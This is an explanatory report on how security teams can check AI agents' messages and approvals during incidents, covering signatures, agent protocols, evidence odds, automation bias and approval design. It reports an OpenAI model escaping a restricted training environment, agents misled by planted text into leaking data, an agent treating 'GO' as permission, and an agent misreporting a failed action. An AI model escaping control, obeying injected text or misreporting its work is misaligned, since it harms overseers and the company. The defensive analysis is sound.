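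The rule also depends on responders being able to stop the model, since a quick decision to pause is of little use if the model keeps running. In September 2026, another OpenAI model reached the internet from a restricted training environment. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

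OpenAI has since introduced a central system called Control Room. In November, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reported that the system stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to do so, and that a monitoring model can trigger the stop itself. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before each response. If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, all requests to the models it covers stop until it recovers.

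For OpenAI's research, such a failure means lost time. If the payments company used the same design, anyone who could disable the control system could stop its customers from paying.

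## How can a receiver check the sender and the claim?

A receiver needs to know who sent a message, whether the sender is allowed to request the action, whether the claim is true, and whether any action the message reports happened. A digital signature can show which agent sent a message, but not whether the agent is right. In the payments example, a phone call to the administrator can raise the estimated chance that the attack is real from 16% to about 79%, while a second agent's summary of the same log adds almost nothing.

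### Who sent the message

A display name is poor evidence of who sent a message, because users can often change it. A researcher took control of the agent Ash by using its owner's name in a new channel. Many chat platforms give each account a permanent identifier, and software that receives messages can compare it with a stored list. This comparison does not help if an intruder has taken over the account.

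A digital signature ties a message to a key. The sender's software uses a private key to compute a short value from the exact text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. If someone alters a single character, the check fails. The receiver also needs a reliable record of which agent owns the key. Otherwise an intruder could sign a message with a new key and claim that the key belongs to the agent.

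Signatures on old messages remain valid, so an intruder who saved last month's signed "all clear" could send it again tonight. Security engineers call this a replay. To prevent it, the sender includes the time and a one-time value, such as a long random number, in the signed text. The receiver might reject any message that is more than five minutes old or whose one-time value it has already seen. It only has to store values from the last five minutes, because it rejects older messages anyway.

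Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do. If an agent's credential expires after ten minutes, an intruder who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it. Tyk's *A2A security*, a vendor's guide, recommends combining short expiry with one-time identifiers and with credentials that work only for the sender they belong to.

None of these measures helps when the agent itself is wrong. If text planted in a log has misled the agent, it still signs its false update with its own key, at the correct time and with a new one-time value, so every check on the sender succeeds. An intruder who controls the agent's machine can do the same with any message, and receives new credentials whenever the agent does.

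### What the agent protocols provide

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to one another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls them the most popular protocols of their kind and lists agent spoofing, in which one agent poses as another, among the risks.

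Under A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its abilities, network address and accepted sign-in methods. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker. If the card is signed, checking the signature reveals the change, but the receiver still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that owns the key. Receivers don't always check signatures by default. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

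The signature on an agent's card does not cover the messages the agent sends later. Red Hat (2025) explains that A2A handles the sender's identity in the connection between the two agents, not in the message text. The receiving agent can therefore check who sent a message, but the proof is lost when that agent copies the text into a chat channel or a handover report. An engineer who reads the copy can rely only on the receiving agent's claim about where it came from.

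A2A also allows an agent to deliver the same notification twice. A receiver that acts on every notification could restart a server twice with no attacker involved, so it has to recognise repeats even on a trusted connection.

*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a further layer from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents. This layer can derive an agent's identifier from the system a company already uses for staff accounts. A signed "badge" then ties the identifier to the agent's card, and other companies can verify the badge even if they have never dealt with that company. The badge shows who published the agent, but as with a signed card, the receiver still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

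### Signed playbooks

Playbooks need protection too, because a forged one could tell a response platform to disable the wrong accounts. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a standard from November 2023, defines a common format for playbooks, with optional signatures. To verify a signature, the receiver's software does the following:

1. It removes the signature value from the playbook.
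2. It puts the rest into a standard layout, so that differences in spacing or field order do not matter.
3. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the content.
4. It uses the signer's public key to check the signature against that hash.

Another party can countersign a playbook, and a company could use this countersignature to record that a reviewer had approved the playbook. The author can also set the dates between which a playbook is valid and revoke it permanently.

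A receiver can miss that a playbook has been revoked, because the revocation mark is part of the playbook itself and appears only in the newest version. An older copy has no such mark, and its signature is still valid. An intruder could supply that copy to a platform that does not look up the latest version. An end date works better because every copy contains it, but authors may leave it out. The standard also leaves the handling of revoked playbooks up to each product.

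Even a current, correctly signed playbook may be the wrong one to run. The signature covers the steps but not the decision to start them, so a false alert could trigger a genuine playbook for shutting down payments.

### Whether the sender may ask for this

A receiver has to check that the sender is allowed to request this action on this system at this time. In the Agentic AI Foundation's account of MCP, two servers share this work. One establishes who the caller is and what rights it has. The server that receives the request decides whether those rights apply there and whether its own policy allows the call.

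The receiver must check a claim against a record that the sender cannot write to. The sentence "the incident commander has approved the shutdown" in a message is only a claim. It may be a lie, or an agent may have dropped the original source when it summarized a note. An engineer can check the approval system or ask the commander. If the receiver is an agent, ordinary software should look up the approval before the agent can act, because a model may treat the words as permission, as one of OpenAI's agents did with "GO".

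A2A defines a status for tasks that are waiting for permission. When an agent reaches a step it isn't authorized to take, it gives the task this status, and the request can pass up a chain of agents to someone who can decide. The current draft of the specification forbids agents from treating the status itself as permission and warns them not to assume that an approval covers later messages about the same task. But it does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it.

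AGNTCY describes a case similar to the payments example. An on-call engineer asks an agent to find out why a checkout is slow and to fix it if that is safe. A specialist agent can read the logs freely, but a rule requires approval before it restarts the payments service. The agent pauses, and the engineer sees the exact action alongside the original goal. If the engineer approves, the agent gets permission to restart only that service for that task, and the permission expires when the task ends.

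Parts of this design do not exist yet, including the permission format and the link between the approval and the paused task. For now, administrators can set standing rules about which tools an agent may use and which need approval.

An A2A request also has no field that names the action, so the receiving agent has to infer it from ordinary text. AGNTCY proposes that the sender declare the action, on condition that a declaration can only narrow the sender's rights. Otherwise, an agent could gain rights by claiming to have them. If an agent declares that it will only read logs, the receiver can refuse a restart that the agent would otherwise have the right to request. If it declares a shutdown that it has no right to order, the receiver still refuses.

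The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a company cannot assume that every tool server checks permissions. Servers that support authorisation must confirm that an agent's token, the digital pass it presents, was issued for that server. MCP's security rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also forbid servers from passing tokens on. Without these rules, a token for reading logs might also work on the server that disables accounts.

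Agents can also use a genuine approval more than once. Shah and Kathrotia cite work showing that this can happen when an agent retries a step, hands it to another agent or resumes after a crash. Each attempt uses a new single-use token, so checking for repeated tokens doesn't detect the reuse. The issuer has to keep a permanent count of how many times agents have acted on each approval.

NIST is still working on these questions. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, and suggested security agents as a possible test case. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. The project is soliciting comments, according to its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

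### Whether the claim is true

The engineer can check a claim most quickly by opening the record it relies on. A record number is safer than a link because the engineer can type the number into the log system, while a link in a forged message could lead to a fake page. The record will show whether the agent invented or misread something, but not what it overlooked.

To check for omissions, the engineer should write a new search instead of repeating the agent's, cover a longer period, and look for every machine that used the account. But if the intruder has altered the logs, its results will be misleading too. The engineer then has to check the claim against another source, such as the administrator's own memory or the records of a separate firewall.

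The strength of such evidence depends on how much more likely it is during an attack than during a false alarm. In the earlier base-rate example, 95 of 590 alerts were real, or 16%. Suppose the engineer phones the administrator, who denies signing in, and that administrators would deny it in 80% of real attacks and 4% of false alarms. A denial could occur in a false alarm if, for example, a program had used the administrator's account. A denial is then 20 times as likely during an attack. The engineer would hear a denial in 76 of the 95 real cases and about 20 of the 495 false ones, so an alert followed by a denial is real about 79% of the time.

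It is quicker to multiply the odds. The odds of a real attack start at 95 to 495. An item that is 20 times likelier during an attack multiplies them by 20, and another that is five times likelier multiplies them by 5:

(95 / 495) × 20 × 5 ≈ 19.2, or about 95%

| Evidence after the alert | Likelihood during an attack compared with a false alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 16% |
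| The administrator denies signing in | 20 times | 79% |
| The administrator denies it, and the firewall shows that the connection came from a salesperson's laptop | 20 times, then 5 times | 95% |
| The administrator denies it, and a second agent summarises the same log | 20 times, then about the same | 79% |
| The administrator does not deny signing in | About one-fifth | 4% |
| The engineer's search finds nothing, but would have missed half of all attacks | One-half | 9% |

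These ratios are invented, and few companies could measure their own. A rough estimate still helps an engineer decide which check to make first. For example, a search that finds nothing lowers the estimate much less than it may seem to.

Multiplying is correct only if, once the engineer knows about the first item, the second would still be five times as likely during an attack as otherwise. This may not be true even when the items come from separate systems. For example, a forgotten backup program that runs under the administrator's account would explain both the denial and an unexpected connection at 2 a.m., so the connection would add little evidence of an attack. The program would not normally run from a salesperson's laptop, so the detail that the connection came from one adds more.

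Two agents that read the same log are an extreme case of evidence that isn't independent. If the log contains a false entry, both will probably report an attack whether or not there is one. An engineer who counted the second report as independent evidence, five times as likely during an attack as otherwise, would put the chance of an attack at 95% when the evidence supported only 79%. The second agent might still catch a mistake in how the first one read the log.

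### Reports limited to what the agent observed

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* describes a system that, like DeepFaith, is designed to keep unsupported claims out of reports. The system monitors a decoy storage area in Amazon's cloud that no employee has a reason to open. It groups visits using only details that Amazon itself records, such as the network address and access key, so an intruder cannot affect the grouping by choosing particular file names.

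An agent then gathers more records about the visitor's account and the storage area. Software gives these to a language model, which writes the report. If the agent did not find a detail, the software leaves out its heading, because a model given an empty field may fill it with a plausible guess.

The researchers staged ten intrusions. They could trace every claim in all ten reports to a record, and nine of the reports were complete. In the tenth case, the intruder listed the files, waited 20 minutes and then opened one. The system treats 15 minutes without activity as the end of a visit, so it reconstructed both parts correctly but reported them as unrelated incidents. Limiting a report to observed evidence prevents invented claims, but the report can still leave out something important.

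These results are weak evidence. The researchers scored their own system, did not compare it with a simpler one and left the names of the models blank. They report a total time of four to five minutes per report, which is hard to reconcile with a 15-minute wait. The version they tested also lacks most of the design's protections against untrusted telemetry. It does not shorten text that outsiders wrote or mark it as data before the model reads it, though the design calls for both.

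### Whether the action happened

To confirm a reported action, the engineer has to look at the system it was supposed to change.

| Reported action | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated a laptop | The command returned no error | Other machines cannot reach the laptop, and the firewall records no new traffic from it |
| Disabled an account | The account page reads "disabled" | A new sign-in fails, and no earlier session is still open |
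| Replaced a password | The new password works | The old password no longer works |
| Restored payments | The servers are running | A test payment succeeds |

Someone other than the reporting agent should check the claim, preferably with a different tool. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which agents had the most trouble recovering when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code, because the agents trusted the data. An agent that queries the same faulty tool again may get the same wrong answer.

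Sometimes a system's current state no longer shows what happened, for example after someone has rebuilt a machine. The engineer then needs a log that the agent cannot edit. In one design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an entry later breaks the chain of hashes. An intact chain shows that nobody altered the entries, but an entry may have been false when the software wrote it.

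Shah and Kathrotia tested how well records of an agent's activity reveal faults. They used 240 runs and put a deliberate fault in 120 of them, such as a reused approval or forged text about a source. A log of the agent's tool calls revealed 17% of the faults. A fuller record, which also covered what entered the agent's memory and which approvals it used, revealed 98%. Neither produced a false alarm in the 120 normal runs. The researchers designed the fuller record to catch these kinds of fault, so it would probably miss more faults of other kinds.

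### A message that is easier to check

An agent can make these checks faster by putting each part of its message in a separate field. The 02:10 message from the payments example might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | An intruder is using the administrator account for the payment servers |
| Evidence | Sign-in log, records 4417 to 4423, from 02:05 to 02:09 |
| Confidence | Probable. A scheduled program could also explain the sign-ins, and the agent has read no other log |
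| Action taken | Isolated one laptop at 02:08; a connection test at 02:09 failed, as expected |
| Action requested | Shut down the payment servers, which needs the incident commander's approval |
| Expiry | The request lapses at 02:25 unless the agent renews it |
| How to verify | Phone the administrator; search the firewall records for connections to the payment servers |

The confidence field includes the other possible explanation because the engineer would learn little from a percentage alone. The expiry time stops someone from carrying out the request an hour later, when circumstances may have changed. The password instruction is left out because it is for different readers and belongs in a separate message.

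An attacker could fill in the same fields, so the last field names people and records but gives no phone numbers or links. The engineer should get those from somewhere other than the message. Ordinary software, not the language model, should add the sender's identifier, the time, the one-time value and the signature.

### Checking the 02:10 message

The original message had none of these fields, but the on-call engineer can still check it. Suppose the company's agents sign their posts, and the engineer finds that the permanent identifier belongs to the company's agent and that the signature is valid and less than a minute old. The engineer can then rule out a stranger using the agent's name and a replay of an old message, but not an error by the agent or an intruder who controls it.

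The company's rules allow the agent to isolate laptops, but only the incident commander may order a shutdown of the payment servers. The approval system contains no such order, so the engineer treats the request as a recommendation. The agent also may not send password instructions to all staff, so the engineer hides that part of the post until the commander can decide on it.

The engineer then tries to reach the laptop from another machine and cannot, which supports the agent's report that it isolated the laptop. The engineer also runs a new search of the sign-in log and finds the administrator's account active since 02:05, as the agent claimed.

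The engineer next calls the administrator on an out-of-band channel, using a personal phone and a number from a printed list. An intruder could be reading the chat or could have changed the number in the company directory. The administrator was asleep and did not sign in. With the ratios above, that answer raises the chance of a real attack to 79%. The firewall records show that the connection came from a salesperson's laptop, which raises the chance to 95%.

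If the administrator had not answered, the firewall record alone would have raised the chance to about 49%. That would probably justify disabling the account, which someone could enable again in a minute, but not stopping payments.

The engineer phones the incident commander, using the same printed list. Even at 95%, a shutdown would cause a far greater loss than it prevented, so the commander orders the account disabled instead. The commander also rejects the password message, because nobody has confirmed where its link leads.

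The agent soon reports that it has disabled the account. The engineer opens the account page and sees that the account is still active, because the agent's command failed. The page also lists an open session from a second laptop, which the agent had not mentioned. The engineer disables the account by hand, closes both sessions, confirms that a new sign-in fails, and isolates the second laptop.

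## Do human approvals, or a second AI, catch wrong messages?

People and second AI models both catch some wrong messages, but they tend to miss false assurances that nothing is wrong. When Microsoft tested its own agent for sorting suspicious emails, analysts using the agent missed 46% of the attacks it had called harmless, while analysts working without it missed 17% of those attacks (Bono, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, 2025). Reviewers do better when a request states what the action would do, and worse after they have answered many requests.

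### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. The on-call engineer in the payments example would make this error by shutting down the servers based only on the agent's request. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not report it, such as a second laptop missing from the agent's update.

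In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier studies and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Their explanation centers on attention. People monitor a machine less carefully when other tasks compete for their time, as happens throughout an incident. The review predates language models, but it fits the case of the Meta employee who followed an agent's bad advice despite knowing it came from a bot.

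People can also trust a machine too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and false alarms are a common cause of disuse. In the earlier base-rate example, only 16% of alerts were real, so an engineer who dismissed every alert unread would be right about five times out of six. The engineer learns from this to dismiss real alerts too, which is called alarm fatigue.

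Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, cites a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security specialists. Respondents reported an average of almost 3,000 alerts a day per organisation and said 63% got no attention. These figures are respondents' estimates, and Vectra AI sells threat detection.

Making an agent more sensitive reduces missed attacks but raises more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. Making it less sensitive has the opposite effect, and when alerts are rare, people are more likely to assume that no alert means no attack.

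### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

James Bono, who works for Microsoft, ran a randomised trial of the company's phishing agent with 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were attacks. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had called malicious listed first. The last group got the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had set the order.

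The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdicts and using explanations from similar emails. Each analyst's queue included one attack that the agent called harmless and one harmless email that it called malicious. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that "malicious" was right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" about 95%.

Analysts using the agent find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute in a calculated scenario where the agent is never wrong and analysts skip every email it calls harmless. Their accuracy is also 77% higher, as measured by F1, which combines the share of attacks they find with the share of their warnings that are right. They cannot raise a false alarm in this scenario, because every email they see is an attack.

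Bono also calculated results for an agent that misses 20% of attacks and is wrong in 20% of its warnings. With that agent, the accuracy gain fell to 48%, and analysts found 5 times as many attacks per minute, or 3.1 times as many if malicious emails were also more common. They found 70% of all attacks, compared with 79% for analysts without the agent. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss.

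The effect of the verdicts themselves is clearest when analysts judged the whole queue:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts' errors without the agent | Analysts' errors with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 18% | 12% |
| Attack | Harmless (wrong) | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% |

Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, analysts who saw that verdict made the same mistake only slightly more often than analysts who didn't. Analysts with the agent also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than those without it. The conclusion is plausible, but each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the true increase in mistakes could be as large as 25 percentage points.

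Analysts missed 2.7 times as many attacks when the agent wrongly called them harmless, but they still caught 54% of them. Checking the emails that the agent has cleared can therefore still be worthwhile, although Bono takes the increase in missed attacks as a reason to stop showing them to analysts, who mostly agree with the agent anyway. If 5 of every 100 cleared emails were attacks, analysts would find about 2.7 of them in roughly three hours, or about one per hour. For a company that could lose $50,000 to a missed attack, that hour of work would be worth the cost.

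*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working security centre. In all seven cases where the companion and the analyst disagreed outright, the companion had written "malicious" and the analyst closed the case as harmless. In one, the companion was clearly wrong. The alert linked to a known piece of malware as background, and the companion reported that malware as if it were on the machine. In the other six, either verdict was plausible. No analyst overturned a "harmless" verdict, either because those verdicts were all correct or because the analysts did not look hard enough to find the wrong ones.

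### What repetition does to approvals

An approval gate holds an agent's action or message until an authorised person accepts it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of human approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, an automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

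Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and does not say how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this test. Its figures from ordinary use still suggest that people approve single steps out of habit. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 97% of permission requests for single steps but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans come up less often and describe the whole task, and either difference could make people read them more closely.

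Adding a person to auto mode would have helped little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16. A manager who treats a person and a model as independent safeguards may overestimate the protection.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, user review was a factor in 105 of 290 problem reports. In 80 reports users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that treats repeated approval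 as growing trust would then give the agent more freedom for the wrong reason.

### What security practitioners say

The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, from 17 organisations, disagreed about automatic action. One analyst considered it too risky, but another argued that delay is more dangerous, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Security chiefs said they had no choice but to automate because of the number of alerts. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of the work on "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag accounts that sign in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

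Most participants preferred a model that assists people to one that decides. The argument for speed covers only steps that are easy to undo.

Participants rated over-reliance as the most serious risk, above invented facts. They blamed inexperience, habit, tiredness and time pressure, and said analysts feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. One manager said that when the tool works well, people skip a review because it is easier, and keep skipping reviews until the model is making decisions nobody meant it to make. A few practitioners admitted they do not always check a model's output.

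The remedies participants proposed partly conflict. A majority wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people, but the extra alarms would add to the workload that makes people careless. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft. Many participants wanted models to give reasons and sources. Others replied that a model can give convincing reasons for a wrong conclusion and that its citations are sometimes unreliable.

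These are opinions from volunteers, mostly in Western Europe, and the interviewers did not measure anyone's error rate. The practitioners' fear of over-reliance, at least, matches the Microsoft result.

### Whether a person still has to approve

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that human confirmation is still necessary, even though companies have designed it badly. All 21 agent products they examined in April 2026 kept people involved in some way, and 15 asked for approval during a task.

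They argue that a model reviewing an agent's actions has to compare them with the user's instructions, which are often vague, and that only the user knows some of the facts it needs. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also mislead the reviewing model in the same way. A person who approves an action or sets a limit states their intention directly, so nobody has to infer it.

Wang and colleagues are equally critical of current approvals. A single coding task can produce dozens of requests, so users click "always allow", and the agent's permissions only grow. They recommend asking people only about risky actions and making permissions easy to withdraw.

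Part of their evidence that fully automated approval is not good enough is that commercial products don't offer it. This is out of date, because Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The point about missing facts has better support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of those seven, and a reviewing model blocked about 54%. People did far better in this study than in Anthropic's test, probably because they knew what they had asked for, needed no technical knowledge and faced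 only 18 requests.

A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Setting rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Cutting the number of requests does not by itself make people more careful with the rest.

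A model may be better at detecting that a command would wipe a machine, but the incident commander is more likely to know whether the company would accept a night without payments.

### A second model as reviewer

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how AI models respond to another tool's claims. They asked 11 model configurations from four vendors whether pieces of real code contained a security flaw. Most versions of the code came with notes from an analysis tool. The researchers had falsified some of these notes to say either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The models could discover either error by reading the code.

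DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Its answers suggest this was because it looked for a check when told the check was missing, but not when told it was there.

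When asked to verify each claim separately, the model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Liu and Gao then tried several ways to get models to check claims.

| Method | Flaws found despite false assurances |
|---|---|
| Present each assurance as a claim to verify, in the same request | Rose from 64% to 82% at first, but only from 38% to 45% on new code |
| Verify each claim in a separate request, then show the reviewer which ones the code contradicts | Rose from 54% to 66% on new code |
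| The same separate check, with Alibaba's qwen-plus | Rose from 78% to 84%, which may be chance |

The separate check also rejected 45% of true warnings about missing checks. This did not reduce deepseek-chat's overall accuracy when the notes were true, because the model still made its own judgement afterwards. But a security team that let such a checker close alerts by itself could miss many real ones.

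During incident response, a reviewing model might accept an assurance such as "no other machine is affected." A team could have software split an update into separate claims and give the reviewer each claim with the original logs. The reviewer would still miss an attack that isn't in the logs. In AIDA, the alert-investigation system described earlier, the reviewing models removed false alarms but found no additional attacks. Liu and Gao tested code and did not include models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the size of the effect on incident messages is unknown.

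### What an approval request should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent, misled by planted text, copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request does not mention what the file contains.

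Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
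| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The further gain from stating the effect may be chance, since only 20 people used each design. Stating the effect also did not help when the problem depended on several linked steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with each of the last two designs. Real reviewers see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did and would probably be less alert.

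Suppose the agent in the payments example asks, "Send evidence.zip to the forensic firm?" The incident commander has already hired the firm, so the engineer has no obvious reason to refuse. A better request would read:

> The agent proposes sending evidence.zip to the forensic firm. The file contains 14 payment records with customers' card numbers (file log, entries 5102 to 5115). The company's rule is "No card data leaves our network." Nobody can take the file back after the firm receives it. The agent has not checked whether the firm needs these records.

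This version quotes the rule next to the effect, so the engineer can see the conflict without reconstructing the agent's work. It also shows that the step is permanent, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends, and identifies a gap in the evidence. Ordinary software should compile this version from its own records, because a misled agent would describe the file wrongly.

Even then, the engineer should not treat the statement as complete. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 107 of 120 unsafe steps, missed seven, and reported that it lacked evidence for the other six. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, so each statement needs a record that the reviewer can open.

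### How many requests one person can handle

None of these studies establishes a safe number of approvals for an incident responder, but a simple calculation shows how quickly a queue builds up. Let *m* be the average time a check takes and *u* the share of the engineer's time that checks take up. If requests arrive at random and checks vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a check begins:

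wait = *m* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Suppose a check takes five minutes, including a phone call. If a request arrives every ten minutes on average, the engineer is busy half the time and requests wait an average of five minutes. If one arrives every six minutes, the average wait rises to 25 minutes, although the engineer still has ten free minutes an hour. A real intruder could use that delay, so with these figures the agent should send one engineer no more than about six requests an hour. An engineer with other work to do could handle fewer.

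The number of reviews per day also matters. At five minutes each, the 76 daily reviews in Canale's simulation would take one analyst more than six hours. Anthropic's testers had become much less careful well before their 76th request.

Combining related steps into one approval request reduces how often the agent interrupts the engineer. The agent could ask once to disable the administrator account, close its open sessions and isolate the second laptop. The engineer should be able to refuse any single step, because a harmful one can go unnoticed in a long plan. The agent should request approval to shut down payments separately.

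### When to ask for a judgement first

A reviewer who judges the evidence before seeing the agent's verdict cannot be influenced by it at that stage. The Microsoft trial gives a rough idea of the benefit and the cost, because one group of analysts never saw the verdicts. Applying its error rates to 100 emails that the agent has cleared, five of them attacks, gives these results:

| | Analyst sees the verdict | Analyst judges without it |
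|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 2.7 of 5 | 4.2 of 5 |
| Harmless emails reported as attacks | 13 of 95 | 33 of 95 |
| Time | About 3 hours | About 4 hours |

The times are in minutes, assuming that Bono's table, which gives about two seconds per email, has the wrong unit. Nobody could examine an email and its attachments in two seconds.

The advantage may shrink once the reviewer sees the agent's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Time pressure did not make these wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A similar method did little for the model deepseek-chat. When the notes contained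 false assurances, it found only about 5 percentage points more flaws if it gave a verdict before reading them.

Software should therefore save the reviewer's first answer, and any disagreement with the agent should lead to a new check or a second reviewer, so that the first reviewer does not simply switch to the agent's answer. This takes too long for a quick, reversible step such as isolating an ordinary laptop. It is more useful before someone closes an alert or declares an intruder gone, because reviewers are most likely to wrongly accept messages that support those decisions. A team can also estimate how often the agent clears real attacks by having analysts review a random sample of closed alerts with the verdicts hidden.

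In the payments example, the software could hold back the agent's 02:40 statement that the intruder was using one laptop and first prompt the engineer to list the machines that had used the administrator account since 02:05. To do so, the engineer would have to search the sign-in log, where the second laptop appears.

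## Who should decide, send and stop what in a coordinated response?

An AI agent can page staff or isolate an ordinary laptop without asking first. A person should decide on steps that are hard to undo, reach many people or commit the company in public. Putting these rules in an agent's instructions does not reliably enforce them. In a 2026 test on real incidents, adding the approval rules to one model's instructions raised the share of its plans that broke them from 36% to 87%. A simple program that checked the plans afterwards removed 466 unapproved actions.

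### A table of authority

How much authority an agent should have depends on how easily people can undo the action, how much it affects, and who receives it. Four levels cover most cases:

- **Alone:** the agent acts, and its software logs the action.
- **Act and report:** the agent acts and immediately tells the on-call engineer.
- **Propose:** the agent prepares the action and carries it out only after a named person approves.
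- **Never:** a person carries out the action. The agent may prepare a draft, but its credentials do not allow it to do more.

| Action | How easily people can undo it | Reach | Audience | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page the person on duty | Easily, apart from lost sleep | One person | Responders | Alone |
| Isolate one ordinary laptop | Within minutes | One employee | Responders and the laptop's user | Act and report |
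| Disable many accounts | Slowly, while work stops | Whole departments | Employees | Propose to the incident commander |
| Message all staff | Not after people have followed the instruction | The whole company | Employees | Propose to the commander and the communications lead |
| Make a public statement | Only by publishing a correction | Customers, investors and the press | The public | Never; the communications lead publishes it |
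| Notify a regulator | Only by sending a correction | The company's legal position | Authorities | Never; a lawyer sends it |
| Close the incident | Easily, but an intruder may have gained days | Everyone who relies on the status | Responders and managers | Never; the commander closes it |

An agent with permission to isolate one laptop could isolate 200, one at a time. The software could prevent this by requiring approval once the agent reaches a cap, such as three machines in an hour. The cap also limits the damage an attacker can do by deliberately triggering false alarms.

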